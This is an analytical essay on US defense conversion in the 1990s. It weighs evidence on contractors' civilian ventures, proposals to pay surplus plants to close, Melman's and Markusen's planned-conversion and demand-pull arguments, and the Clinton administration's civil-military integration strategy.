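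These cases support Weidenbaum's view that contractors underestimated civilian testing and costs. But Boeing fixed its cars within a few years, so the cases don't show that contractors could never learn. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University and a leading advocate of conversion, largely agreed with Weidenbaum about what had gone wrong. He told the Los Angeles Times that a converting contractor needed "a complete technical and economic redesign of the company" (*Irvine Hopes to Lead Conversion in Defense Firms*, 1990). Weidenbaum concluded from these failures that contractors shouldn't try to convert, but Melman thought they should retrain their managers and workers first.

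A list of disasters also leaves out partial successes. The General Electric division that made heat shields for missiles cut the military share of its business from 100 to 50 percent between 1967 and 1980, through projects such as factory-built housing. Government support for the housing ended in 1973, but the division sold 450 houses to Saudi Arabia through a Japanese partnership and made $6 million. General Electric lost interest in such projects in the early 1980s, when military contracts became plentiful again and a new chairman wanted only businesses that ranked first or second in their markets.

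### Where the failure rates come from

Writers on conversion sometimes cite failure rates of 80 or 85 percent. Bergstrom gives both, and her footnotes lead to *Defense Conversion: Bulldozing the Management*, a 1992 *Foreign Affairs* article by Adelman and Augustine. The two rates measure different things, and neither is the share of conversion projects that failed.

The 85 percent figure, from a 1990 report by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, is the share of conversion projects that defense contractors considered "doomed to failure", so it measures their opinion. The 80 percent figure is the share of defense contractors' commercial acquisitions that a study for General Dynamics found unprofitable. An acquisition like Grumman's bus company may involve no military workers or plants.

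Bergstrom subtracts the 85 percent from 100 and treats the remaining 15 percent as an estimated American success rate. She then compares it with Pentagon-funded projects in the former Soviet Union, where 12 of 34, or 35 percent, were at least initially successful. But the 15 percent comes from a forecast by contractors, not from a count of results like the 35 percent.

The agency had also reviewed the subject in 1966, and both of its reports concluded that failures were much easier to find than successes. This agrees with Weidenbaum's account but, like his account, doesn't give a failure rate. Failures may be easier to find partly because a trolley car breaking down in Boston gets more attention than a contractor selling a valve to a civilian buyer.

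The people behind these figures also had a stake in the argument. David Morrison, reviewing Adelman and Augustine's book *The Defense Revolution*, was not surprised that it supported the defense industry, given who wrote it. General Dynamics had chosen to stay in defense and shrink. The figures may still be roughly right, but they lack a comparison with civilian companies, whose new products and acquisitions often fail too.

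### Whether 1945 is a precedent

Adelman and Augustine rejected the fast changeover after the Second World War as a precedent, because it was "reconversion", in which companies returned to the products they had made before the war. *The Call to Conversion* (1992), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, repeated their point when it argued against diverting defense money to civilian projects.

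Weidenbaum's history can be used to test the claim, because the end of World War II affected two kinds of company at once. Makers of cars, rubber and steel returned to their old products easily, helped by pent-up demand and wartime savings. Most of the aircraft companies had been small workshops before the war and had no civilian business of comparable size to return to. They tried making buses, dry-cleaning equipment, artificial hands and stainless-steel coffins. According to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, Convair made kitchen ranges and freezers, and Fairchild made radio cabinets and wheeled toys.

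The results were poor. Between 1946 and 1948 the major aircraft companies' sales fell to a tenth of their wartime peak, and the companies lost more than $50 million. They abandoned or sold most of the new businesses, and the Korean War soon brought them back to military work.

Both groups sold into the same postwar boom, so a general lack of demand can't explain why the aircraft companies did so much worse. This is good evidence for Adelman and Augustine's claim. It also suggests that the aircraft companies of 1945, rather than the car makers, are the right comparison for the contractors of the 1990s.

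The comparison has limits. The $50 million was the companies' total loss, including the damage from the collapse in aircraft orders, so it doesn't isolate the new products' results. The Korean War also ended the experiment after five years, and a few ventures lasted. *Defense Companies* says Grumman used its spare aluminum capacity after World War II to make canoes and truck bodies, a business that still led its market in the early 1990s. A related subsidiary won a contract in 1986 for 99,150 mail trucks. But this success may be partly reconversion, because Weidenbaum dates Grumman's first truck bodies to 1931.

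### Letting people and capital go

If contractors can't convert, the market can adjust only if they release resources that others can use. General Dynamics is the standard example. It employed 105,400 people in 1987 and 85,000 by the fall of 1991, and it planned to have 63,000 by the end of 1994. It also cut planned investment and research, and tied executives' bonuses to the share price. The bonuses paid in 1991, during mass layoffs, were about three times the executives' annual salaries, and the board dropped the bonus plan that November.

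Dial and Murphy (1999), in *Incentives, Downsizing, and Value Creation at General Dynamics*, calculated that the company's shareholders had gained almost $4.5 billion by 1993, a return of 553 percent with dividends reinvested. Shareholders could put that money into growing industries, as the theory recommends. But Dial and Murphy (2021), in *Downsizing and Value Creation at General Dynamics*, stressed that very few companies in declining industries achieve such results. The market doesn't reliably produce them without unusual management.

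General Dynamics also did much of its shrinking by selling businesses to other contractors. It sold its fighter business to Lockheed, its missile business to Hughes and its space launcher business to Martin Marietta. The shareholders' capital left the defense industry, but the plants and many of the workers stayed.

Weidenbaum's evidence also raises doubts about how easily engineers move to civilian work. Surveys from the 1960s showed that a large share of the engineers and scientists who left military and space companies went to other companies doing government work. Those companies have fewer jobs to offer when the whole industry is shrinking. A company's military department might also lay off engineers while its civilian departments were hiring them.

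### How surplus plants survived

Sapolsky and Gholz doubted that the market would be allowed to work. In 1993, at a dinner later known as the Last Supper, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry told contractors that the industry had to restructure. A wave of mergers followed. But Sapolsky and Gholz counted the plants six years after the dinner and reported in *The Defense Monopoly* that no weapon assembly line had closed since.

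The mergers mostly changed who owned the plants. Lockheed Martin kept three military aircraft lines open, in California, Texas and Georgia. Northrop, Grumman and Vought had nine plants making aircraft structures before they combined, and all nine were still open in 1997. The same companies quickly closed surplus capacity in satellites and space launch, where they also had commercial customers. Sapolsky and Gholz took this as a sign that politics was keeping the weapons plants open.

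A final assembly plant might employ 10,000 people. During the Cold War, members of Congress had some reason to defer to the armed services about which weapons the country needed. Without a Soviet threat, they could vote to protect local jobs at little apparent risk to national security. In 1995 the Navy decided to build all its submarines at Electric Boat in Connecticut. Newport News, a rival shipyard in Virginia, lobbied against the plan, and in 1996 Congress gave the yard a submarine contract over the Navy's objections. The two yards later divided the work, each building parts of every submarine.

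They estimated that the Army's heavy divisions and the Marines needed about 2,100 tanks, while the country owned 16,000. They saw no strategic reason to order more, though many of the remaining tanks could equip the National Guard and reserves.

Sapolsky and Gholz understated how much the industry had shrunk. In their 1997 article, they found the fall in contractor employment strikingly small because employment was still almost 600,000 above its 1976 low. But by Thomson's estimates, private defense jobs fell by 40 percent from their 1987 peak to 1996. Plants stayed open with far fewer workers, so lobbying preserved production lines much better than it preserved jobs.

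They objected mainly to aid in the form of weapons contracts, not to retraining or grants to towns. Evidence that surplus orders kept plants open is therefore weak evidence against the conversion programs.

### Paying plants to close

Unlike the other advocates of shrinking, Sapolsky and Gholz thought that letting the market decide was a mistake, because a contractor could lobby successfully for another contract to keep open a plant that would otherwise close. They wanted the government to buy out surplus plants, compensate the workers and towns, and demolish the buildings. The buyout would be a one-time cost, while unneeded production required spending on materials and overhead every year.

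They gave no total cost but noted that the Pentagon had paid its own civilian employees $25,000 to leave. Paying 100,000 contractor employees the same amount would cost $2.5 billion, before any compensation for companies and towns. They argued that the government would save money even if it had to pay workers their full salaries indefinitely.

*Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* (Gholz and Sapolsky 1999) also proposed changing what the remaining contractors were paid for. Companies had earned little on research and made their profits on long production runs, which gave them a reason to lobby for production. Under the proposed "private arsenal system", contractors would earn a fair return on research and prototypes alone. This was the paper's answer to the fear that the country would need its closed plants in a future war. After the First World War, the Navy built no new submarines for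 ten years but kept developing the technology, and it had an effective design for the next war.

Ann Markusen and other supporters of planned conversion started from the same political problem. The Economic Policy Institute (1992), which published work by Markusen, argued that military production was so concentrated in certain regions that it made them vulnerable to cuts and fueled resistance to using defense money efficiently. On this view, workers and towns left without help have good reason to fight the cuts, so conversion planning helps make a smaller military budget possible. Even Goldman and Kapstein, who doubted that plants could convert, recognized that mass layoffs create a political problem for officials from the affected districts.

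Sapolsky and Gholz had reached a similar conclusion about the Clinton administration's merger payments. Most of the money went to companies, which left workers and local officials free to lobby against closures. Both sides therefore expected people who lost their jobs without compensation to resist. They disagreed about whether a payment to leave would be enough or whether workers and towns needed new jobs.

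The federal government didn't seriously try either approach for private defense workers. The $159 million of retraining money that reached them between 1993 and 1997 would have been enough to give only about 6,400 people $25,000 each.

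## The case for planned conversion and public demand

Supporters of planned conversion accepted much of Weidenbaum's account of why contractors failed in civilian markets, but they thought government could remove the causes. Seymour Melman wanted every military plant to prepare for civilian work before its orders stopped. Ann Markusen, an economist at Rutgers University, and Greg Bischak put more emphasis on the need for customers. They expected contractors to move into transit or pollution control if public money paid for that work, as it had paid for missiles.

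The conversion movement brought together peace groups and unions. Melman had co-chaired SANE, a peace organization, and founded the commission on conversion where Bischak later worked. The International Association of Machinists and the United Auto Workers, which had many members in weapons plants, also supported conversion planning.

### Melman's plan

Melman wanted to rebuild civilian industry as well as protect military workers. He wrote in *Two Futures for the American Economy* that about 30 percent of the country's engineers and scientists did military work, and he thought their absence was ruining American manufacturing. Between 1975 and 1984, wages in Japanese industry rose by 51 percent and machinery prices by only 7 percent, which gave manufacturers a growing reason to buy new machines. In the United States, wages rose by 75 percent and machinery prices by 82 percent. Melman blamed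 military contractors' tolerance of high costs, which he thought had spread to the companies that make machinery.

A comparison of two countries can't establish that military spending caused economic decline, and a 1992 review essay in The American Prospect concluded that Melman and like-minded writers had overstated the link. But Melman's plan for converting the plants doesn't depend on that link.

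Representative Ted Weiss of New York put the plan into a series of bills. *The Economic Conversion Imperative* (Melman, 1990) described one of them, H.R. 101, which required an alternative-use committee at every military factory, base and laboratory with at least 100 people. Management would name half the members and employees the other half. The committee would have access to all the facility's data and write a complete plan for using its people and buildings after the Pentagon work ended.

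In *The Economics of Conversion*, a 1988 interview with Multinational Monitor, Melman argued that the committees had to be compulsory because managers had no reason to plan for civilian work while the Pentagon was paying them, and their careers depended on staying in military work. He wanted the planning done locally because the people in a plant knew its capabilities better than officials in Washington did.

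The bill also required retraining for managers and engineers who had spent ten years or more on Pentagon work. A civilian manufacturer normally tests a prototype, fixes its faults and retests it before starting production. Military programs often tested and produced at the same time, a practice called concurrency, so serious faults appeared only after the product was in use. Melman thought contractors had carried this habit into their failed buses and trolley cars.

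Workers would receive up to two years of income support to reduce their fear of military cuts, paid from a fund equal to 2 percent of Pentagon purchasing. *Converting the Cold War Economy* (Markusen and Hill 1992) reproduces figures that put prime contracts at $137 billion in 1988, so the fund would have received about $2.7 billion a year. At $25,000 a person, that would support about 110,000 people at a time. Contractors laid off more people than that in both 1993 and 1994, so the fund would have been strained unless it had built up savings or most workers had found new jobs quickly.

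Weiss's bill also called for a year's notice before a closing, which would give the committees and workers time to act. Markusen and Hill cite General Dynamics' fighter plant in Fort Worth, where more than 3,000 people lost their jobs without a day's warning. (They say that the plant shut down, but it went on making fighters and later passed to Lockheed.)

The weakest part of the bill dealt with customers. A council under the Secretary of Commerce would encourage states, cities and counties to draw up budgets for repairing roads, water systems and other public works. Melman expected these plans to exceed $5 trillion, but he described no federal money to carry them out. Even a plant with an excellent plan for building subway cars could therefore have found that no city was able to buy them.

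### Why the bills failed

Weiss had slightly more than 50 co-sponsors for an earlier bill in early 1988 and 74 for H.R. 101 in August 1990, fewer than the 218 members who make up a House majority. Congress had considered the idea before. *From Swords to Plowshares* (1992) cites Senate hearings on a conversion bill in 1964 and another bill in 1977.

Other members offered milder versions. Senator Christopher Dodd proposed grants of up to $100,000 for alternative-use committees. Senator Joseph Lieberman and Representative Rosa DeLauro wanted to let military companies put some of their profits into tax-free accounts for civilian equipment or retraining. Lieberman's bill required only 90 days' notice, and only for some employees. Melman disliked weaker bills. In 1989 he compared three House proposals and found that only Weiss's guaranteed advance planning and access to company data.

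By 1992 the main conversion bills were stuck in committee, and Congress was using the annual defense authorization to fund retraining and technology instead. A 1993 bill would have made alternative-use committees a condition of defense contracts. ProPublica's *Defense Alternative Use Committee Act* lists the bill's last major action in March 1994.

Markusen and Hill blamed the bills' failure on resistance from the Pentagon and its contractors, and Melman called the Defense Department the most vocal opponent. He also thought many members of Congress had become skilled at winning military contracts for their districts and saw conversion as a threat to a reliable source of votes. These explanations come from supporters of the bills. Some opponents, including Weidenbaum, doubted that contractors could convert at all. The committees would also have taken much control away from managers, who would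 have had to open their books and share planning with employees.

Workers and activists tried voluntary conversion planning in the 1980s at sites including the Quincy shipyard near Boston, a McDonnell Douglas aircraft plant in California and a Unisys defense computer plant in Minnesota. They formed coalitions, sometimes with middle managers, to look for new products. None did as well as its supporters had hoped. Markusen and Hill found that the groups lacked help with marketing and finance and often faced hostile senior managers.

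Congress never required the committees, so Melman's full plan remains untested. The voluntary efforts suggest that a legal requirement could have forced managers to take part but couldn't have provided them with customers. Markusen and Hill wanted to keep the committees and add technical help, which plants would receive only if their planning made progress.

### Orders as well as research

By 1992 Markusen and Hill were arguing that government needed to create markets for new products as well as pay for research, an approach called demand-pull policy. They pointed out that contractors accepted poorly paid military research because it could lead to production orders about ten times as large. Gholz and Sapolsky later drew the opposite lesson from much the same fact and wanted to make the research itself profitable.

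Early orders matter partly because of the learning curve, the fall in a product's cost as its makers gain experience. Suppose the cost of a part falls by 20 percent each time total output doubles. If the 1,000th part costs $100, the 32,000th will cost about $33. Private buyers who can wait have good reason to let others buy the expensive early parts. A government that needs the product immediately can pay the early price, so that private customers can buy later at a lower one.

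Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on a single chip, are a standard example. Powers and Markusen write that the wider semiconductor industry, which makes these chips, found important early markets in government, mainly the Pentagon. *Beyond Spinoff*, a 1992 book by John Alic, Lewis Branscomb and three colleagues, similarly found, according to the review in The American Prospect, that the sheer volume of Pentagon spending dominated the industry's early years and moved it down the learning curve until commercial buyers took over.

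By 1980 commercial buyers dominated the semiconductor market. Military purchases rose by 60 percent between 1980 and 1985, but their share of the industry's output fell from 9 to 5 percent, according to Markusen and Hill. Melman was less impressed by the example, saying that the main discoveries in solid-state physics had not depended on the military and that Japan had gained most of the commercial benefit from making circuits smaller. If he was right, a government can pay for the early stages of an industry and still see much of the production go abroad.

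The Boeing 707 is a less direct case. Boeing risked its own money on a prototype before it had a government order, then developed both the airliner and a military tanker from it. Markusen, in an essay for The American Prospect, instead described the 707 as a tanker that Boeing had turned into a profitable airliner. The Air Force's tanker orders did help pay for engineering and production experience that Boeing could also use on the 707. But Boeing had sold airliners before, so the case doesn't show that public orders can turn a company with no civilian experience into a commercial manufacturer.

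Public orders for a civilian service could also help an industry grow. Powers and Markusen cite the Air Mail Act of 1925, which greatly increased demand for flights because the government needed to move mail. In the 1990s, the government could have taken the same approach by buying clean vehicles or solar panels in quantity. The Technology Reinvestment Project instead paid for research without arranging for civilian buyers.

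### Which markets received public orders

Advocates proposed very large spending programs. In 1990 the National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament listed $165 billion a year in new public spending, including $33.5 billion for cleaning up toxic and radioactive waste and $10 billion for electric railways. Markusen and Hill expected that halving the military budget would free $150 billion a year, and wanted to redirect half of it. They assigned $40 billion to the environment, health and world development, $20 billion to infrastructure and education, $10 billion to civilian research, and only $5 billion to direct help for companies, workers and communities.

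Military spending fell by about a third instead of half, and President Clinton's proposal for new infrastructure spending failed early in 1993. Some public orders went ahead anyway:

| Market | What advocates wanted | Public orders in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Electric railways, mass transit and cleaner vehicles | Projects under the 1991 surface transportation act, new air traffic control systems and some transit technology |
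| Clean energy | Large purchases of solar panels and efficient lighting | Too few to build a large industry; Powers and Markusen were still asking for them in 1999 |
| Environmental cleanup | Treatment of toxic and radioactive waste | Cleanup contracts, which attracted some military contractors |
| Telecommunications | Investment in public networks | Government contracts for information systems and services |

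Bischak writes in a brief for Foreign Policy In Focus that the orders for air traffic control, cleanup and information systems drew military contractors into civilian work. This supports his view that contractors go where the funding is, but he gives neither the value of the orders nor the number of military workers who moved to them. Congress passed the transportation act, a general program, before the Clinton initiative. Laura Wolf-Powers, who co-wrote *A Just Transition?*, said in The American Prospect that the act had stimulated employment but was one of only a few such policies.

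Advocates' forecasts for the wider economy are harder to defend. Markusen and Hill warned in 1992 that large military cuts without strong government guidance would worsen stagnation. The government provided little of the guidance they wanted, yet total employment grew strongly. Powers and Markusen answered in 1999 that many of the new jobs were in low-paid services. That may be a good argument about job quality, but the general slump Markusen and Hill had feared did not happen.

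Their more hopeful forecasts went untested. The National Jobs for All Coalition's *Disarmament, Economic Conversion, and Jobs For All*, for example, estimates that a shift to civilian spending would create 5.11 million jobs, 750,000 more than it would eliminate, but the government never made a shift on that scale.

### Whether civilian agencies could replace the Pentagon

Governments can back the wrong technology. Markusen and Hill acknowledged that American support for nuclear power and military robotics had disappointed, and that Japan had spent billions in the 1970s on an aerospace industry that ended up making mostly parts. They took these failures as evidence against promoting a technology without a clear public need. They wanted the departments responsible for health, energy and transportation to run competing research programs and buy products that served their missions.

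That would give government a better basis for choosing, but it wouldn't reproduce the Pentagon's power as a customer. The armed services could pay a very high price for a better missile and order it in large numbers. A city buying buses has a tight budget and may want a different design from other cities, as Boeing discovered with its trolley cars. Demand-pull policy would probably work best where one agency buys a standard product for its own use, as the Postal Service did with Grumman's mail trucks.

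Markusen and Hill also challenged the claim that military plants are unsuited to making other products. They argued that the public hears mostly about failures because a company that converts successfully drops off the list of military contractors. Kavlico, a California company that once made 85 percent of its sales from missile sensors, moved into advanced car parts. A few examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that some military skills transfer. Contractors might also do better selling to public agencies than to consumers, since even companies with no experience in consumer markets knew how to bid for government contracts. But if civilian agencies accepted the same high prices as the Pentagon, contractors would have little reason to change the habits that Melman wanted to remove.

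### Political support

The most difficult objection is that civilian programs lack the political support that weapons have. In 1990 Melman expected mayors, road builders, librarians and others who would gain from public spending to form a coalition for it. He cited a CBS–New York Times poll in which about 66 percent of respondents favored major new spending on neglected public needs. But poll support doesn't create an organized lobby, and the coalition he expected did not win the spending he wanted.

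The explanation in Markusen's essay is that the people who would gain from civilian spending were numerous and scattered, and most paid little attention to the defense budget. They were up against contractors, the Pentagon and Congress, which the defense analyst Gordon Adams had called the Iron Triangle. In her account, large contractors dismissed conversion and asked for help with arms exports, subsidies for mergers and the privatization of military laboratories and depots. The Clinton administration largely agreed, partly because it feared looking weak on defense.

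Markusen expected conversion itself to weaken this opposition. In the spring of 1992 Congress restored $3 billion for the B-2 bomber and $4 billion for the Seawolf submarine, and she and Hill said it did so solely to protect jobs and companies. Jobs were clearly a strong motive, though some members may also have wanted the weapons. But Congress would have to pass a conversion program, despite this opposition, before the program could reduce the pressure to buy weapons.

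Markusen admitted that the leading books on conversion, including those she admired, had no political strategy for achieving it. Bischak hoped that scientists and unions would lead the effort, as dissenting scientists had led earlier campaigns against nuclear fallout and missile defense. But both groups had a stake in military spending. Markusen reported that 69 percent of aeronautical engineers, 34 percent of physicists and astronomers and half of aircraft assemblers depended on Defense Department projects. Unions asked for conversion once cuts were unavoidable, but they seldom opposed military buildups, and they lobbied hard for particular weapons when their members' jobs were at risk.

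## The case for one industrial base serving both markets

Advocates of civil-military integration asked less of contractors than Melman or Markusen did. A missile maker could keep making missiles if it bought more parts from civilian suppliers and, where possible, made military and civilian goods in the same factories. These advocates mainly wanted a cheaper and better-equipped military.

According to Markusen's essay in The American Prospect, the 1992 book *Beyond Spinoff* was the template for the Clinton administration's version of the idea. Alic, Branscomb and their co-authors thought spin-off had become too slow and expensive to rely on. They wanted the Pentagon to buy from companies that served both markets and the government to invest in promising technologies through agencies outside the Defense Department. The administration followed much of this advice but put the Pentagon in charge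 of its main dual-use program.

Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon purchasing official who had moved to a defense consulting firm, proposed 16 steps toward integration in *Defense Conversion* (1995). One was to have companies bid a price instead of having the government calculate it from their costs. William Perry, who became Secretary of Defense in 1994, was in a position to try such changes. The White House's *Second to None* set out the administration's full strategy in February 1995.

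### Why the Pentagon wanted civilian suppliers

The argument started with electronics. As the semiconductor market shifted from military to commercial buyers, commercial chips became faster and more reliable than the ones in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* (1997). Civilian electronics companies released new products every three or four years, while a new military system typically took ten years or more. Perry (1998) wrote in *Defense Must Open the Commercial Door* that commercial industry had once ridden on the Defense Department's shoulders and that the positions were now reversed.

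A separate supply base was also expensive. According to the White House, the inflation-adjusted cost of building a weapon had risen 5 to 7 percent a year since the Second World War. At that rate, costs double every 10 to 14 years, so a steady budget buys fewer and fewer weapons. The military was paying $10 for chips virtually the same as ones that sold commercially for $1. A chip bolted to a car's engine block could meet military requirements for heat, vibration and humidity at a tenth of the price.

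Military rules about how to make a product could be as costly as rules about how it performed. One maker of shotgun ammunition had three automated machines that each made 240 rounds a minute. The Pentagon's process rules kept the company from using them for nearly identical military shells, which it made at fewer than 100 rounds a minute in total.

During the Gulf War, the Army needed satellite navigation receivers quickly. The military model cost $34,000 and would have taken 18 months to arrive, so the Army bought a commercial model that cost $1,300. This became a favorite example of what integration could save. But the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) mentions that the commercial model had a few performance trade-offs, so some of the military model's higher price would have paid for extra capability.

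Supporters of integration also saw shared production as a way to prepare for a future war. They expected civilian factories to serve as reserve capacity, because a plant that already made both military and commercial parts could increase its military output in an emergency. Gholz and Sapolsky would instead have kept design teams at work and let surplus plants close.

### The 1995 strategy and the rules it had to change

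Many civilian companies refused to sell to the Pentagon on its usual terms, so the strategy depended on changing the purchasing rules. In the Gulf War the Air Force placed an emergency order for 6,000 commercial two-way radios from Motorola. The Pentagon waived its technical specifications, but the law still required officials to certify that they were getting the lowest available price. Motorola's commercial division didn't keep the records to prove this, and a false statement could have been a felony. In the end the Japanese government bought the radios and donated them to the war effort.

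The first part of the strategy was dual-use research. The Pentagon would share the cost of developing technologies that civilian companies were likely to produce in large numbers. One example was the multichip module, which combines several chips in a single unit and can help guide a missile or control a car engine. Much of the money went through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon agency that had created the forerunner of the Internet. (It was called DARPA before 1993 and has been again since 1996.)

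Civilian companies worried about losing control of their inventions if they took this money. ARPA could use agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from the federal purchasing regulations and limit the government's claim on patents and technical data. The armed services got the same authority in February 1994. The TRP, the largest of the dual-use programs, required companies to pay at least half the cost of a project.

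The second part was to make military and civilian goods on the same production line. The radar in the F-22 fighter contained 2,000 small modules, which originally cost $8,000 each, or $16 million per aircraft. The Air Force and ARPA worked with contractors to bring the price below $2,000, and hoped to lower it to a few hundred dollars by adding high-volume civilian production. Hughes Aircraft and Delco Electronics formed a joint venture that made both the fighter module and a version that warns school bus drivers when a child is too close. Workers could switch the line from one to the other in less than two hours.

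The White House presented the radar as a success for shared production, but the price had fallen by three-quarters before any large civilian market existed. The rest of the saving depended on selling to carmakers, for whom the device was still too expensive. The military had also bought the modules only for demonstrations, so the normal purchasing rules hadn't applied.

Those rules were a problem for regular production. TRW had both military and automotive divisions, and the Air Force was testing whether a company line that made circuit boards for trucks could also make them for the F-22. The Air Force hoped to save 30 to 50 percent but had to work around its own contracting procedures to avoid disrupting the truck business. A later reform, the Single Process Initiative, let a company use one management system and one set of manufacturing practices throughout a plant, but it didn't remove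 the special accounting that came with cost-based contracts.

The third part was to put commercial components into weapons. The main obstacle was the Pentagon's 31,000 military specifications and standards, or milspecs, which prescribed in minute detail how to make and test products. Before June 1994, a program manager needed a waiver to buy a commercial product. Perry reversed the rule, so that managers needed a waiver to use a milspec. When ordering a jet engine, for example, the Pentagon would state the thrust and durability it wanted and let the manufacturer decide how to build the engine.

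In October 1994, Congress also passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which told agencies to prefer commercial products and waived many demands for information that companies don't normally collect. The act raised the limit for simplified purchases from $25,000 to $100,000. A second act in 1996 broadened the definition of a commercial product.

Even after the rules changed, someone still had to pay to prove that a commercial chip could survive extreme temperatures, or to redesign it to fit an old weapon. The Pentagon planned to share these costs among programs and to design new weapons around commercial parts from the start. When it asked for proposals for a high-altitude surveillance drone, its only absolute requirement was a price of no more than $10 million per aircraft. Fourteen teams responded with designs that relied heavily on commercial technology.

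### How much integration could save

The most dramatic price comparisons were a poor guide to total savings. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that a secure telephone made to military specifications cost ten times as much as a commercial version. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994) points out that the commercial phone came out months later and used cheaper, better technology.

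Individual studies had found that government purchasing rules added 20 to 60 percent to costs. For the defense industry as a whole, the Office estimated that far-reaching reform could save 5 to 10 percent, or roughly $10 to $20 billion a year at 1992 spending levels. The Office considered this estimate uncertain because it relied on a small industry survey and the Defense Science Board's assumptions about efficiency. Savings on new weapons would probably take at least seven to ten years to appear.

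Savings would be limited because much of the money went to work that was hard to integrate. Of the $180 billion that private companies received for national security work in 1992, prime contractors kept $99 billion and passed the rest to their suppliers. Assembling a complex weapon has little in common with civilian production. Components are much easier to make for both markets, but many suppliers were already doing so. The Office therefore thought the most important benefit might be preserving a capable defense industry on a smaller budget.

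Results were hard to measure even after the reforms began. By June 1996 the Pentagon was claiming savings of at least $2 billion from the milspec changes alone, based on the limited number of programs it had studied. The Congressional Research Service noted that nobody knew how separate the two industrial bases were or how much the separation cost.

Six years later, the National Research Council's *Equipping Tomorrow's Military Force* (2002) concluded that an integrated industrial base had "remained elusive". The individual successes usually required purchasing officials to take unusual steps at some risk to their careers. The Pentagon's profit formula also rewarded contractors for investing in their own facilities, which encouraged them to keep work in-house instead of buying from civilian suppliers. Gansler was still arguing for integration in *Democracy's Arsenal* (2011).

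### Why integration is different from conversion

The White House denied in 1995 that the TRP was a conversion program. It said that the program's customer was the Pentagon and that the program would support spin-off only if that kept a technology available to the military or made it cheaper. The White House agreed with Weidenbaum that most defense contractors could not change their high-cost habits enough to compete in civilian markets. It wanted them to form partnerships with civilian companies that already knew how to sell and how to control costs.

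The administration itself had encouraged the confusion. In April 1993 President Clinton called the TRP a key part of his conversion plan and nicknamed it "Operation Restore Jobs". Jay Stowsky of the University of California recounts this in *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) and says the officials who designed the program never saw it as a conversion or jobs program. *Defense Technology*, part of a 1993 Clinton administration progress report, more cautiously described integration as "just one part" of successful conversion.

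The two aims therefore call for different measures of success. If the school bus device had made F-22 radars cheaper, integration would have succeeded even if Hughes remained a military supplier and hired no displaced workers. A conversion advocate would instead count the people and plants that had moved into civilian work.

Integration can even eliminate defense jobs. If the Pentagon replaces a $10 military chip with a $1 commercial one, the company that made the military chip loses the order. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected job losses among purchasing officials, the contractor employees who dealt with them, and staff at government laboratories and depots that duplicated private ones.

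White, Bell and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (1996) that paying for a dual-use product also doesn't guarantee integration, because cost or regulation may keep civilians from buying it.

### The dual-use programs of the 1980s

The Pentagon had already tried to develop technology for both markets, but its programs drifted toward military products. The Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program began funding advanced chips in the early 1980s. Strategic Computing, a ten-year, billion-dollar DARPA program to advance machine intelligence, started in 1983. According to *Computer technology*, a review of the program's history in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA tried to win over the armed services with an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

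Stowsky judged both programs moderately successful at finding military uses for technologies that commercial companies were already developing. But manufacturers responded by specializing in military versions, and some built entirely separate production lines for them. This widened the separation between commercial and military production, which the programs were meant to reduce.

He blamed the way officials had to justify the spending. Money from the defense budget needs a military justification, and the easiest one is that industry would not do the work without federal help. Companies are least likely to pay for features that only the military wants, so officials who rely on this argument tend to fund those features.

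The TRP's designers tried to avoid the problem by requiring companies to share costs and including civilian firms in project teams. SEMATECH, an industry-led consortium to improve semiconductor manufacturing, was an earlier model. The government helped fund it from fiscal year 1988.

Stowsky saw the same danger in the National Flat Panel Display Initiative of 1994. Foreign companies made more than 90 percent of the world's flat panel displays, and the Pentagon wanted American suppliers. It offered research money to companies that committed to mass-producing displays in the United States and to meeting military needs. Those needs included screens that worked in desert and Arctic temperatures and came in nonstandard sizes, which few civilian buyers wanted. The White House compared the initiative to an insurance policy that it could cancel. Stowsky doubted that the Pentagon would give up a supplier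 once it depended on one.

### Objections from both sides

Members of both parties supported purchasing reform, so conservatives objected mainly to the research programs. Many members of Congress thought a shrinking defense budget should pay for traditional military development, and some skeptics doubted that government could choose commercial technologies well.

Critics also argued that companies would have done much of the research anyway. The government couldn't disprove this, and many recipients of TRP grants said the money had only sped up investments they were already planning. Speeding up research may be worth paying for, but it is a weaker reason for a grant than creating a technology that would not otherwise exist. If officials instead choose projects that no company would pay for, they risk repeating the mistakes of the 1980s.

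Advocates of conversion objected that integration preserved military production under another name. That description is fair, since integration's supporters openly wanted a stronger defense industry. The objection is a more serious criticism of the federal conversion budget, which counted spending on integration as conversion. Markusen's essay adds that the strategy offered little to workers at risk of losing their jobs, because it put long-term technology development ahead of job creation.

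Markusen also thought Gansler's plan would undermine itself. When military and civilian companies share technology, it spreads to other countries faster. Gansler's answer was to spend more on military research to keep the United States ahead. But the newest weapons need the most secrecy and the most unusual performance, which make them harder to build in the same factory as civilian products. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of radar-absorbing materials, which the military kept separate to protect its lead.

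## How far the largest contractors moved into civilian markets

Writers in the 1990s usually judged a prime contractor's progress toward civilian work by its defense dependency:

Defense dependency = military sales ÷ (military sales + civilian sales)

This fraction can fall because civilian sales grow or because military sales shrink. Take a company with $7.5 billion in military sales and $2.5 billion in civilian sales, which makes it 75 percent dependent on military sales. To reach 40 percent without losing any military business, it would have to raise its civilian sales to $11.25 billion, more than four times their old level, which would nearly double its total sales. It would also reach 40 percent with no civilian growth if its military sales fell to about $1.67 billion, which would cut its total sales by more than half.

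| Route from 75 to 40 percent | Military sales ($ billions) | Civilian sales ($ billions) | Likely effect on military workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop new civilian products | 7.5 | 11.25 | Some may move to civilian work |
| Buy civilian companies | 7.5 | 11.25 | Little change |
| Sell military businesses | 1.67 | 2.5 | Most get a new employer |
| Lose military orders | 1.67 | 2.5 | Most lose their jobs |

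Of these routes, only new products can count as conversion. Companies usually combined several routes, so a lower share is weak evidence of conversion without the sales figures behind it.

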